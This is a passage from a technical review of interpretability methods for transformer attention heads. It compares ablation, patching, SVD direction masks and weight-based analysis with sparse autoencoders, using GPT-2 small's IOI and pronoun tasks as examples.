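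Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, which deletes all the head's OV directions at once. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every text, later components may depend on that vector, and zero ablation removes it along with any information about the text. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them.

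Patching replaces a head's output with the same head's output on one other prompt. Path patching limits the replacement to chosen routes through the model. Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads by replacing only the part of each head's output that reaches the logits without passing through other heads.

It is tempting to think of all three as "removing" a signal, but they can change it by very different amounts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. Suppose a direction has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and let $\bar a$ be the midpoint. Setting the activation to $v$ gives

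$$\mathrm{dose}(v) = \frac{2(\bar a - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the partner's activation, and 0 at the midpoint between them, where the signal is neutral. If the two activations are 5 and 1, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. If they are 5 and 4, it gives a dose of −9. The experimenter doesn't choose these doses, because they depend on the two activations. Mean ablation usually gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for an individual pair of prompts.

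### What removing heads established

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test their whole IOI circuit. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit's 26 heads alone achieve 87% of the model's performance. Each of the 26 also changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some combination of removals.

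If the model relies on finding the repeated name, as the account holds, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With another mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare how the two respond. They responded alike when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Something outside the circuit was performing the circuit's function when parts of it were missing.

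Even a reliable measurement of a head's importance wouldn't show how many jobs the head does. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right name through one OV direction and subtracts 1.5 through another. Removing the whole head lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the head looks unimportant. Removing just the first direction lowers the logit by 2, and removing just the second raises it by 1.5. An experiment on IOI prompts would also miss any job the head does only on other kinds of text.

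### Other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal backup name movers. Four of these eight also behave much like ordinary name movers in the intact model.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this exchange on their own IOI prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups'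 response accounts for part of the recovery.

Testing heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where guessing gives 0.5. Measuring the effect of removing each head scored about 0.60, and the best of the attribution methods, which estimate each head's effect from the intact model, scored 0.67. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers scored 0.94. Looking for heads that are active together scored 0.93, but removing the heads it selected matched removing the known backups less closely. In twelve further cases with other groups of heads, the before-and-after comparison agreed with measured repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

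McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that layers compensate for each other even in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues guessed was the cause of compensation, can't be the whole explanation.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for removing the name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, and they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

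Compensation also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on general text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

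Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual vector shorter, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, $z$ is the correct token's original logit and $\Delta_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response

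$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{head}} .$$

If a logit is 15, a head adds 0.5 to it, and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation tends to change the scale the most.

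*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation is mostly a fixed relationship that already exists before anyone removes anything. Its experiments cover four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judge whether a statement is true or false. In each one, one or two MLP neurons carry over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed those neurons' activations by measured doses and tracked 81 later directions, mostly neurons and some singular directions. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

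$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose}.$$

In 52 cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the direction helped more as the main signal got weaker. A component that switches on only when the main signal fails would produce a bend in the line, but no bend appeared between doses of 1 and −1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested also followed a line, all with a negative slope.

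A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model, though. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the backup name movers already contributed 0.57 toward the correct answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* covers only IOI and one true-or-false task, and it selected directions that had readable tokens about truth or falsity. But it shows that changing a single direction can trigger compensation, just as removing a whole head can.

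### A mask on every direction

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents the most systematic method for testing individual directions. The method keeps GPT-2 small's weights fixed and attaches a mask $m_k$, an adjustable number between 0 and 1, to every singular direction in the model's heads and MLPs. It then trains the masks to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions on one task.

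For an OV direction, the mask mixes the activation on the original prompt with the activation on an altered prompt that has a different answer. With $x$ for the head's attention-weighted input and $x'$ for the corresponding input from the altered prompt, the direction writes

$$\sigma_k \big( m_k\, (x \cdot u_k) + (1 - m_k)\, (x' \cdot u_k) \big)\, v_k^\top .$$

A mask of 1 leaves the direction unchanged, and a mask of 0 patches it completely from the other prompt. For a QK direction, the mask multiplies the direction's term in the attention score, so a mask of 0 removes that term.

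Ahmad and colleagues don't mix the two prompts' scores for QK, partly because a useful direction could look useless if the altered prompt happened to produce a similar score. QK masks therefore have the same weakness as zero ablation. A QK direction may keep a high mask because attention depends on its usual contribution, even if that contribution contains no information about the answer. To keep a high mask, an OV direction has to carry something that differs between the two prompts.

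The training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\|\, p_{\mathcal M}\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_{\mathcal M}$ are from the original predictions $p$ and is zero when they are identical. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds the same amount for every unit of mask and so pushes unneeded masks to zero. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.00015.

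The paper tests three tasks: IOI, the greater-than task ("The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13") and the gender pronoun task ("So David is a really great friend, isn't").

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

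A KL divergence of 0.21 means that, on geometric average, the masked model gives the tokens the original would choose about 19% less probability than the original does. The masked model therefore behaves much like the original on IOI and pronouns. The percentages of directions kept are small, but the model has about 37,000 maskable directions, so 8.7% is still around 3,200. A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01, so the count includes some that training has almost switched off.

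The greater-than result is much weaker. Exact match presumably measures how often the masked and original models rank the same token first, which happened only a third of the time here. That might be harmless, since many years are correct and a small change in probabilities can alter which one ranks first. It matters more whether the masked model still gives later years higher probability, but the paper reports no accuracy for this. The claim that over 95% of the directions can be removed "with minimal impact on performance" is therefore not well supported for this task.

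The learned masks gave lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or choosing directions at random. This supports choosing directions by their effect on the task. The comparison doesn't test whether the singular basis is better than another basis, since all three methods use it.

The QK masks broadly agree with the known IOI circuit. Name movers, backup name movers and the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 have higher average masks than other types of head. The backups are hard to find by removing one head at a time. They may show up here because training the masks weakens directions all over the model at once, which may weaken the name movers enough for the backups to matter.

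A mask near zero is harder to interpret than a high one. In the greater-than task, the paper reports how often a QK direction gives its highest score to the last two digits of the first year ("14" in the example).

| Head and direction | Highest score on those digits | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9, direction 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6.9, direction 7 | 83.3% | Below 0.00001 |
| 9.1, direction 31 | 100% | 1.00 |
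| 9.1, direction 26 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |

Training switches off directions 7 and 26, even though they pick out the right token most of the time, because of the penalty on keeping directions. If two directions do the same job and one is enough, keeping both doubles the penalty, so training drops one. The mask then shows that the model can work without that direction, given those that remain, but the intact model may still use it. Whole-head ablation can likewise miss a head's contribution when other heads can do the same job.

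### Three directions in head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues examined three QK directions in the name mover head 9.6 to find out what the kept directions do. They numbered directions from 1 and compared the contributions that different source tokens receive.

| Direction | Mask | Label in the paper | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Start of sequence | First token 20–25 times as high as later ones |
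| 7 | 0.64 | Entities against actions | "Jerry" 2.87, "Mary" 2.78; "went" −4.33, "gave" −4.17 |
| 28 | 0.97 | Salience of entities | "Kevin" 5.22, then 2.07 at his second mention; "the" 0.50, "of" 0.15 |

The direction with the highest mask ranks 28th by singular value, so a researcher who looked at only the top ten would have missed it.

The values for direction 7 are contributions to the attention score. The average gap between names and action words is about 8, which becomes about 1 after the division by 8. Other things being equal, the direction therefore makes the head about 2.7 times as likely to attend to a name as to an action word. The head must still get much of its selectivity from elsewhere.

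The label for direction 28 fits less well. The word "and" scores 2.92 to 3.85, higher than the 2.07 for Kevin's second mention. The direction responds to early names and to the word joining them, so it could be tracking the phrase "Kevin and Susan" rather than the importance of each person.

None of the three directions distinguishes Mary from John. Direction 7 favours both names over verbs, and direction 28 favours first mentions, which both names have. These two directions could help the head find the candidate names, but the choice between them must come from other directions, such as those that receive the S-inhibition signal. Directions 7 and 28 also seem to be parts of one function, attending to names. Direction 1 is the best candidate for a separate function because it concerns the first token, where heads attend by default.

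Similar descriptions of other name movers are not all equally well supported. In head 9.9, direction 16 scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower than the first, which cuts the odds of attending to the second mention by about a quarter. This plausibly helps the head avoid the repeated name. In head 10.0, direction 20 reportedly favours the correct name, but only in 54–59% of cases. Guessing would give 50% if the comparison is between the two names.

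These labels come from patterns in the values on IOI prompts. A high mask is evidence that a direction matters for the task, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet distinguish a direction's causal role from a correlation.

### Swapping the pronoun directions

The pronoun experiment is a more direct test of cause and effect. It used OV directions whose writing directions favour words such as "his" or "she" and whose activations differ between prompts where the answer is "he" and prompts where it is "she". One of these, 9.7.1 (numbered from zero here), has an average activation of 0.115 on the "he" prompts and −0.453 on the "she" prompts.

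The test replaces each activation $a_k$ with the average $a'_k$ for the opposite gender. It adds the resulting change,

$$c \sum_k \sigma_k\, (a'_k - a_k)\, v_k^\top ,$$

to the last token's final residual vector. At $c = 1$ the activations have the strength they would normally have on the other kind of prompt. Larger values exaggerate the change. The table gives the average logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, with the share of correct predictions that flipped in brackets.

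| Directions swapped | Prompts | Original | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender directions | "he" | 2.53 | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) |
| All gender directions | "she" | 2.84 | 1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) |
| Masculine only | "he" | 2.53 | 0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) |
| Feminine only | "she" | 2.84 | 2.05 (2.8%) | 0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) |

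Ahmad and colleagues write that these edits flip predictions "with perfect accuracy", but all or nearly all predictions flip for both "he" and "she" only at five times the natural strength. At natural strength, the edits flip most "he" predictions and hardly any "she" predictions. Doubling the strength is still not enough for "she", and the next value they tried was five times.

The result seems lopsided because the edit adds a constant push towards "she", regardless of its strength or the directions involved. The swap itself seems equally strong in both cases, since going from $c=1$ to $c=2$ moves the logit difference by 2.72 on "he" prompts and 2.74 on "she" prompts. The step from the original model to $c=1$ should be about the same size, but it is 3.63 for "he" and 1.83 for "she". Both figures are off by about 0.9 logits in favour of "she", as are those for the masculine-only and feminine-only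 swaps. The paper doesn't discuss this offset. One possible cause is a bias term that the code left out when recomputing the logits.

Without that push, a swap at natural strength would leave the average difference at about −0.2 on "he" prompts and 0.1 on "she" prompts, almost a tie between the two pronouns. Turning a typical "he" prompt into a typical "she" prompt would take a shift of about 5.4 logits, and the selected directions provide about 2.7. This small set of directions therefore accounts for roughly half of the difference in the output, which is substantial but well short of control over the pronoun. The rest comes from other directions and components.

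The edit is also a limited test because it changes the residual vector after the last layer, where no head or MLP can respond to it. This rules out compensation, but the experiment then measures only the directions' direct effect on the logits. The edits to the inhibition channel showed that the name movers use that signal, but this edit can't show whether later heads use the pronoun signal. The sign of the effect was largely predictable, because the selected directions write pronouns and have different activations for the two genders. The size of the effect at natural strength is more informative. At five times that strength, the edit creates a signal that the model's heads don't normally produce, so a complete reversal is weak evidence of how the model chooses pronouns on real text.

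### Choosing between the two

Removing a head is the better way to test whether the model needs it, because this removes everything the head writes and the result doesn't depend on how the head is divided into parts. Changing one direction can show which part of the head matters, or reveal two parts that cancel each other. In either experiment, a small effect may mean that the component is unimportant or that other components have compensated for the change. Distinguishing these explanations requires removing several components together or holding later components at their normal outputs.

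There are far more directions to test than heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each one takes 144 ablations and testing every pair takes about 10,300. Those heads have 18,432 QK and OV directions, which make about 170 million pairs. Learning all the masks together avoids this search. Ahmad and colleagues used 1,000 or 2,000 training prompts per task and a single graphics processor. However, each mask describes a direction's value alongside one particular set of other masks, and a new task needs new training.

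Changing one direction usually disturbs the model less than removing a head, since the head's other directions still work as before. The result can still be unlike anything that occurs in normal use. If a researcher swaps one pronoun direction and leaves the others alone, the residual stream contains signals for both "he" and "she". Setting an activation to zero can also be an extreme change, whether it belongs to one direction or 64. To limit the disturbance, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation, or using path patching, and all three work for directions too.

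The most serious limitation of the masks is that they can only strengthen or weaken the singular directions the SVD provides. A function that lies between two of them is out of reach. In the small head from the earlier sections, suppose again that $(1,0,0)$ marks a female name and $(0,1,0)$ a male one. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ that simply scale the two directions, the head writes

$$(0,\; m_2,\; 3m_1) \quad\text{for female names and}\quad (0,\; -m_2,\; 3m_1) \quad\text{for male names.}$$

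These outputs always have the same length, so no choice of masks can remove the response to female names and keep the response to male names. If a task depended only on female names, the training would have to keep both directions, and a researcher might report two functions when the model has one. Similarly, a function spread evenly over all 64 directions of a head would look like 64 small functions.

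Ahmad and colleagues recognise this restriction and suggest letting the directions change during training. A simpler check, like the rotation control suggested earlier for QK scores, would be to retrain the masks on randomly rotated directions that leave each head's matrices unchanged. If the rotated directions needed about as many masks to reach the same KL divergence, the sparse masks would mostly reflect how little of each head the task requires.

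## What can be learned without data

The SVD of a head's query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) matrices requires no prompts, because it depends only on the matrices, which are fixed once training ends. Learning the masks that scale the resulting directions takes at least 1,000 prompts. "Without data" here means without any text beyond what was used in training. Most of the steps in explaining a direction require more than these matrices.

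| Step | Needed besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Factorising a QK or OV matrix | Nothing |
| Comparing directions from two heads | Nothing |
| Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary | Nothing |
| Naming a direction | A person, a language model or a list of concepts |
| Splitting one attention score into directions | One run of the model on one prompt |
| Measuring how much inputs vary along a direction | A sample of inputs |
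| Learning task masks | 1,000 or 2,000 training prompts, with altered versions |
| Describing a signal from the contexts where it occurs | A text corpus |

Vocabulary projection only ranks tokens, so somebody still has to name each direction by deciding, for example, that "fire" and "flame" belong together. Gentile and colleagues call their method for CLIP data-free because it explains directions without a dataset of images, but it still relies on a long list of phrases. To check that the directions respond to what their descriptions mention, they searched CC12M, a large collection of captioned images, for the images most similar to each direction, and had a vision-language model rate how well these fitted the description. The ratings were high in all four layers, and highest in the last. This check shows which images are most similar to a direction, but not how often an ordinary image activates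 it.

### Gain and use

A singular value is the factor by which the head amplifies an input along $u_k$. It doesn't depend on how often or how strongly real inputs point in that direction. Suppose an OV matrix has two directions whose activations on real text have the typical sizes shown here.

| Gain | Typical activation | Typical amount written | Share of squared Frobenius norm | Share of mean squared output |
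|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99% |

An analyst who looked only at the weights would study the first direction and might drop the second, even though the second produces nearly all of the head's output.

The weights set an upper limit on how much a head can write along each output direction. In GPT-2 small, a normalised residual vector has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, and an attention-weighted average of such vectors can't be longer. Leaving biases aside, a head can therefore never write more than $27.7\,\sigma_k$ along $v_k$. If $\sigma_k$ is 0.01, the limit is about 0.28. Testing a sample of prompts could not establish this limit for every input. But the weights set no corresponding minimum, so a head may write almost nothing along a direction with a large singular value.

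The limit is much looser for a QK matrix, because a direction's term contains two activations. Each can be as large as 27.7, so the term can reach $768\,\sigma_k$. A direction with a singular value of only 0.1 could add 76.8 to a score, or 9.6 after the division by 8. QK directions with small singular values can therefore matter, as some of them do in Pythia.

### Weighting the decomposition by data

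With a sample of inputs, an analyst can combine gain and use in a single decomposition. Let $C$ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which is the average of $x^\top x$ over the sample. For an OV matrix, the inputs are the attention-weighted averages that the head actually reads. If another matrix $B$ replaces $M$, the mean squared error in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert xM - xB \rVert^2 = \lVert C^{1/2}(M - B) \rVert_F^2 ,$$

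where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is $C$. The Eckart–Young theorem then applies to $C^{1/2}M$ instead of $M$. Write the SVD of this product as $\sum_k s_k a_k b_k^\top$, and let $r_k = C^{-1/2} a_k$ (with a pseudoinverse if some directions never occur in the sample). For every input in the sample,

$$xM = \sum_k s_k\, (x \cdot r_k)\, b_k^\top .$$

Each activation $x \cdot r_k$ has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different activations averages to zero. So $s_k$ is the root-mean-square amount the head writes along $b_k$ on this data. The writing directions $b_k$ are still orthonormal, but the reading vectors $r_k$ generally aren't.

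The small head from the earlier sections shows the difference. When half its inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and half are $(0,0,1)$, the plain SVD splits a single operation in two. The weighted matrix is

$$C^{1/2}M = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&3\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one singular value, $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, and one writing direction, $(0,1,3)/\sqrt{10}$, so the weighted SVD keeps the operation whole.

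The plain and weighted decompositions have the same terms if the activations of the plain directions are uncorrelated, in the sense that $u_k^\top C\, u_l = 0$ whenever $k \neq l$. The weighted singular values are then $\sigma_k \sqrt{u_k^\top C\, u_k}$, which is gain times root-mean-square activation, so the order of the terms can still change. If the inputs spread evenly in all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity and the order also stays the same.

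The drawback is that the directions now depend on the sample. News articles and computer code would give different matrices $C$, and so different directions for the same head. This is acceptable in compression, where the goal is to preserve outputs on a certain kind of text. Sanyal and colleagues describe two compression methods, ASVD and SVD-LLM, that adjust a weight matrix for the activations before factorising it.

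### A feminine direction that barely separates "he" from "she"

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that the first OV direction of head 11.7, which they call L11.H7.SV0, has almost the same activation whether the prompt calls for "he" or "she". From the weights, it looks like an excellent candidate for choosing pronouns, because its singular value is 22.07 and its top tokens are "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". The table compares it with the first direction of head 10.9, which also promotes feminine words.

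| | Head 11.7, first direction | Head 10.9, first direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 22.07 | 9.15 |
| Mean activation, "he" prompts | 0.755 | −0.273 |
| Mean activation, "she" prompts | 0.774 | 0.652 |
| Root-mean-square amount written | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation of amount written | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Learned mask | 0.000013 | 1.00 |

The two rows on amounts written follow from the reported means and standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of "he" and "she" prompts.

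The direction in head 11.7 has a high gain and is strongly active, so weighting by the second-moment matrix would still rank it far above the one in head 10.9. But it writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, which raises the logits of feminine words whether or not they are right. An analyst would have to subtract the mean from the inputs first to expose this, which replaces $C$ with the covariance matrix. The second-moment matrix is better for reproducing a head's output, while the covariance matrix is better for finding what distinguishes one prompt from another.

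An OV direction keeps a high mask only if its activation differs between the original and altered prompts, so the near-zero mask doesn't show that the model could do without this direction. Setting its activation to zero would remove about 17 units of output from every prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues add a constant 1 to each input, which gives every reading direction an entry that contributes the same amount on all prompts. This may explain the steady activation. If that entry is close to 0.75 here, the direction is mostly a bias. Anyone with the weights can check the entry without running the model.

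All these prompts come from the pronoun task, and the activation could vary much more on other text. Ahmad and colleagues note that the directions their method selects depend heavily on the dataset.

### Do large singular values point to common inputs?

Training shapes the weights in response to activations, so gain and use need not be unrelated. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for a connection in BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They first asked which singular values training had changed, using random matrices as a baseline. If a large matrix has $m$ rows and $n \ge m$ columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its singular values lie almost entirely between

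$$s(\sqrt n - \sqrt m) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt n + \sqrt m).$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range and distribution of singular values expected of a large random matrix with independent entries. Values outside that range suggest learned structure, and finding them takes no data.

Staats and colleagues then collected activations from ordinary text and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. For each singular vector on a matrix's input side, they recorded the largest cosine similarity with any eigenvector. In a middle layer of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices had large singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix, and the corresponding vectors overlapped strongly with the eigenvectors. The singular values of the attention output matrix $W_O$ stayed within that range, and its singular vectors showed little overlap, although there was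 some in a later layer of Pythia. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the overlaps exceeded 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in 768 dimensions.

These overlaps are good evidence that the weights contain information about the inputs. If a head's reading directions were exact eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the activations along them would be uncorrelated, and the plain SVD would give the same directions as the covariance-weighted one, though possibly in a different order. But a match with any eigenvector counts as overlap, even if the activations hardly vary along it. A strong overlap therefore shows that the weights and data share an axis, but inputs may rarely lie along it.

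To test whether the singular values affect the model's performance, Staats and colleagues divided them into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the effect shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. The main exception was the MLP matrices, where removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle, the surprising result that gives the paper its title.

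The shape of the matrix could explain this. In a square random matrix, the smallest singular values are already near zero, so training can't make them stand out by shrinking them. In a rectangular random matrix, they start well above zero, so a value below the random range can be a result of training. Llama's key and value matrices are rectangular, and they also have unusually small singular values whose vectors overlap with the data.

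Small singular values can also become important after a model is fine-tuned (trained further). Removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The version of *Small Singular Values Matter* presented at NeurIPS in 2025 reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

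This seems at odds with Gentile and colleagues, who found that the writing directions of CLIP's heads changed very little during fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and matrices, but both results could also hold in one model. A change of size 0.1 is negligible beside a singular value of 10 but as large as a singular value of 0.1, so fine-tuning could leave the main directions nearly unchanged while greatly altering the smallest ones.

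The evidence for individual heads is indirect. Staats and colleagues factorised the stored matrices of whole layers, which combine all the heads, and the singular values of stored matrices are partly arbitrary. The random baseline would also need adjusting for a head's QK or OV matrix, because the entries of a product of two thin random matrices aren't independent.

### How much of a head's rank do inputs use?

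Sanyal and colleagues worked with each head's own QK matrix. Using the importance score described earlier, they kept the fewest directions whose scores add up to a chosen share of the total. The table gives the results for the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, which their method marked as most redundant. The unmodified model has an F1 of 83.01 on the same questions.

| Share of importance kept | Directions kept, average of 64 | Number needed if all were equally important | F1 |
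|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 58 | 83.24 |
| 80% | 38 | 52 | 83.09 |
| 70% | 29 | 45 | 82.85 |

These heads use their directions unevenly, but they depend on more than a few of them. This is compatible with the finding that a few directions often account for a single attention score in GPT-2, since those directions can differ from one pair of tokens to another.

Sanyal and colleagues also ranked directions by singular value alone, which needs no data, with the same rule for how much to keep. In layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, tested on questions about news articles, this ranking kept about ten more directions per head than the ranking that included variance, but its F1 was only 20.73, compared with 59.77. The unmodified model scored 70.81. In the image model ViT-B, including variance helped much less, and its advantage grew from 0.10 to 0.74 percentage points of accuracy as more directions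 were removed.

Little data was needed. Increasing the sample from 100 to 19,548 examples changed the F1 of the truncated RoBERTa layers by only 0.25. In MiniLM, a smaller model, one example gave the same F1 as 256. The choice of layers also still worked when the sample came from one question-answering dataset and the test from another.

These tests suggest that a small sample is enough to find the directions a model uses regularly on a familiar task. They are less informative about directions it uses rarely. A direction for an unusual subject would have little variance in almost any small sample, so the method would discard it, and the F1 score would fall only if the test questions required that direction.

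The results were also less clear outside question answering. In ViT-B, truncating the three layers marked as redundant, while keeping 90% of their importance, lowered accuracy from 81.08% to 77.94%. Truncating the three layers before them, which the method had not marked, lowered it to 77.92%.

### Choosing between weights and text

Working from the weights alone takes little compute. Factorising every QK and OV matrix in GPT-2 small requires roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on a short paragraph, and the results can be reused for every later task. Using only the weights also avoids sampling bias. Gentile and colleagues make this argument against methods that explain CLIP's heads from their activations on a large image dataset, because those explanations partly reflect which images the dataset contains. The argument applies more to finding the directions than to naming them,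 since the list of concepts or language model used for naming has its own biases.

The larger benefit is that the SVD can find directions that no test prompt triggers. Suppose a direction responds to a subject that comes up about once in a million tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of not including that subject, but the SVD finds the direction as easily as any other. The Pythia head whose token lists covered food and clothing is a possible example, because the prompts in that study were mostly about other things.

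The weights alone don't show when a direction is active. An analyst can't use them to distinguish a direction that matters once in a million tokens from one that never matters, or a direction that promotes "he" in some contexts and "she" in others from one that always promotes "she". A list of the tokens a direction promotes can still suggest which text to try. If the list contains words about insurance, a few prompts about insurance and a few similar ones about something else are enough to see whether the direction's activation changes.

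## Comparison with features learned from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations a model produces as it processes text, without using the model's weights. It can therefore find features that no analysis of a head's matrices could reveal, but it doesn't describe what a head does with those features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An analyst picks one place in the model, such as the residual stream before layer 9, runs the model on a large amount of text and collects the vectors that occur there. In the setup that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use, the SAE turns each vector $a$ into a list of coefficients $z$ and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them. With vectors as rows,

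$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a - b)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + c\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction of length one that stands for a feature, and $m$ is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in $a$. Training adjusts the two offsets $b$ and $c$, the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and all the $d_j$ to minimise, on average,

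$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. This gives a dictionary of directions and, for any text, the few that are active at each token. A person or a language model usually names each direction by looking at the passages where it is most active.

The penalty also causes some reconstruction error. If a vector contains a single feature with strength $s$, the coefficient that minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 gets a coefficient of 0. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

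| | SVD of one head | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most 64 per matrix in GPT-2 small | Thousands to millions |
| Orthogonal | Yes, on each side of the matrix | No |
| Activations | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Training | None | On a large sample of activations |
| Reconstruction error | None if all terms remain | Nearly always some |
| What it describes | What the head does to an input | Which features are present |

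An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a test in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training. An SVD reproduces a head's matrices exactly, but this advantage shrinks when a researcher keeps only a few directions.

The last row of the table matters most when choosing between the two methods. An SAE on the residual stream might show that a feature for "this name has occurred before" is active at the second "John", but not which head wrote it or which later heads read it. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, points out that even an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. The SVD describes how a head would respond to an input, but not whether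 that input occurs.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) argues for the SVD mainly because it avoids the training that learned features require. The paper applies the SVD to the feed-forward (MLP) matrices of the GPT-2 family and calls each rank-one term a detector-effector unit, because one singular vector detects an input pattern and the strength of the match determines how much of the other vector the unit writes. It then measures how much each unit contributes to a prediction. The paper reports that this method is orders of magnitude more efficient than those that train a second model and stays faithful to the original weights.

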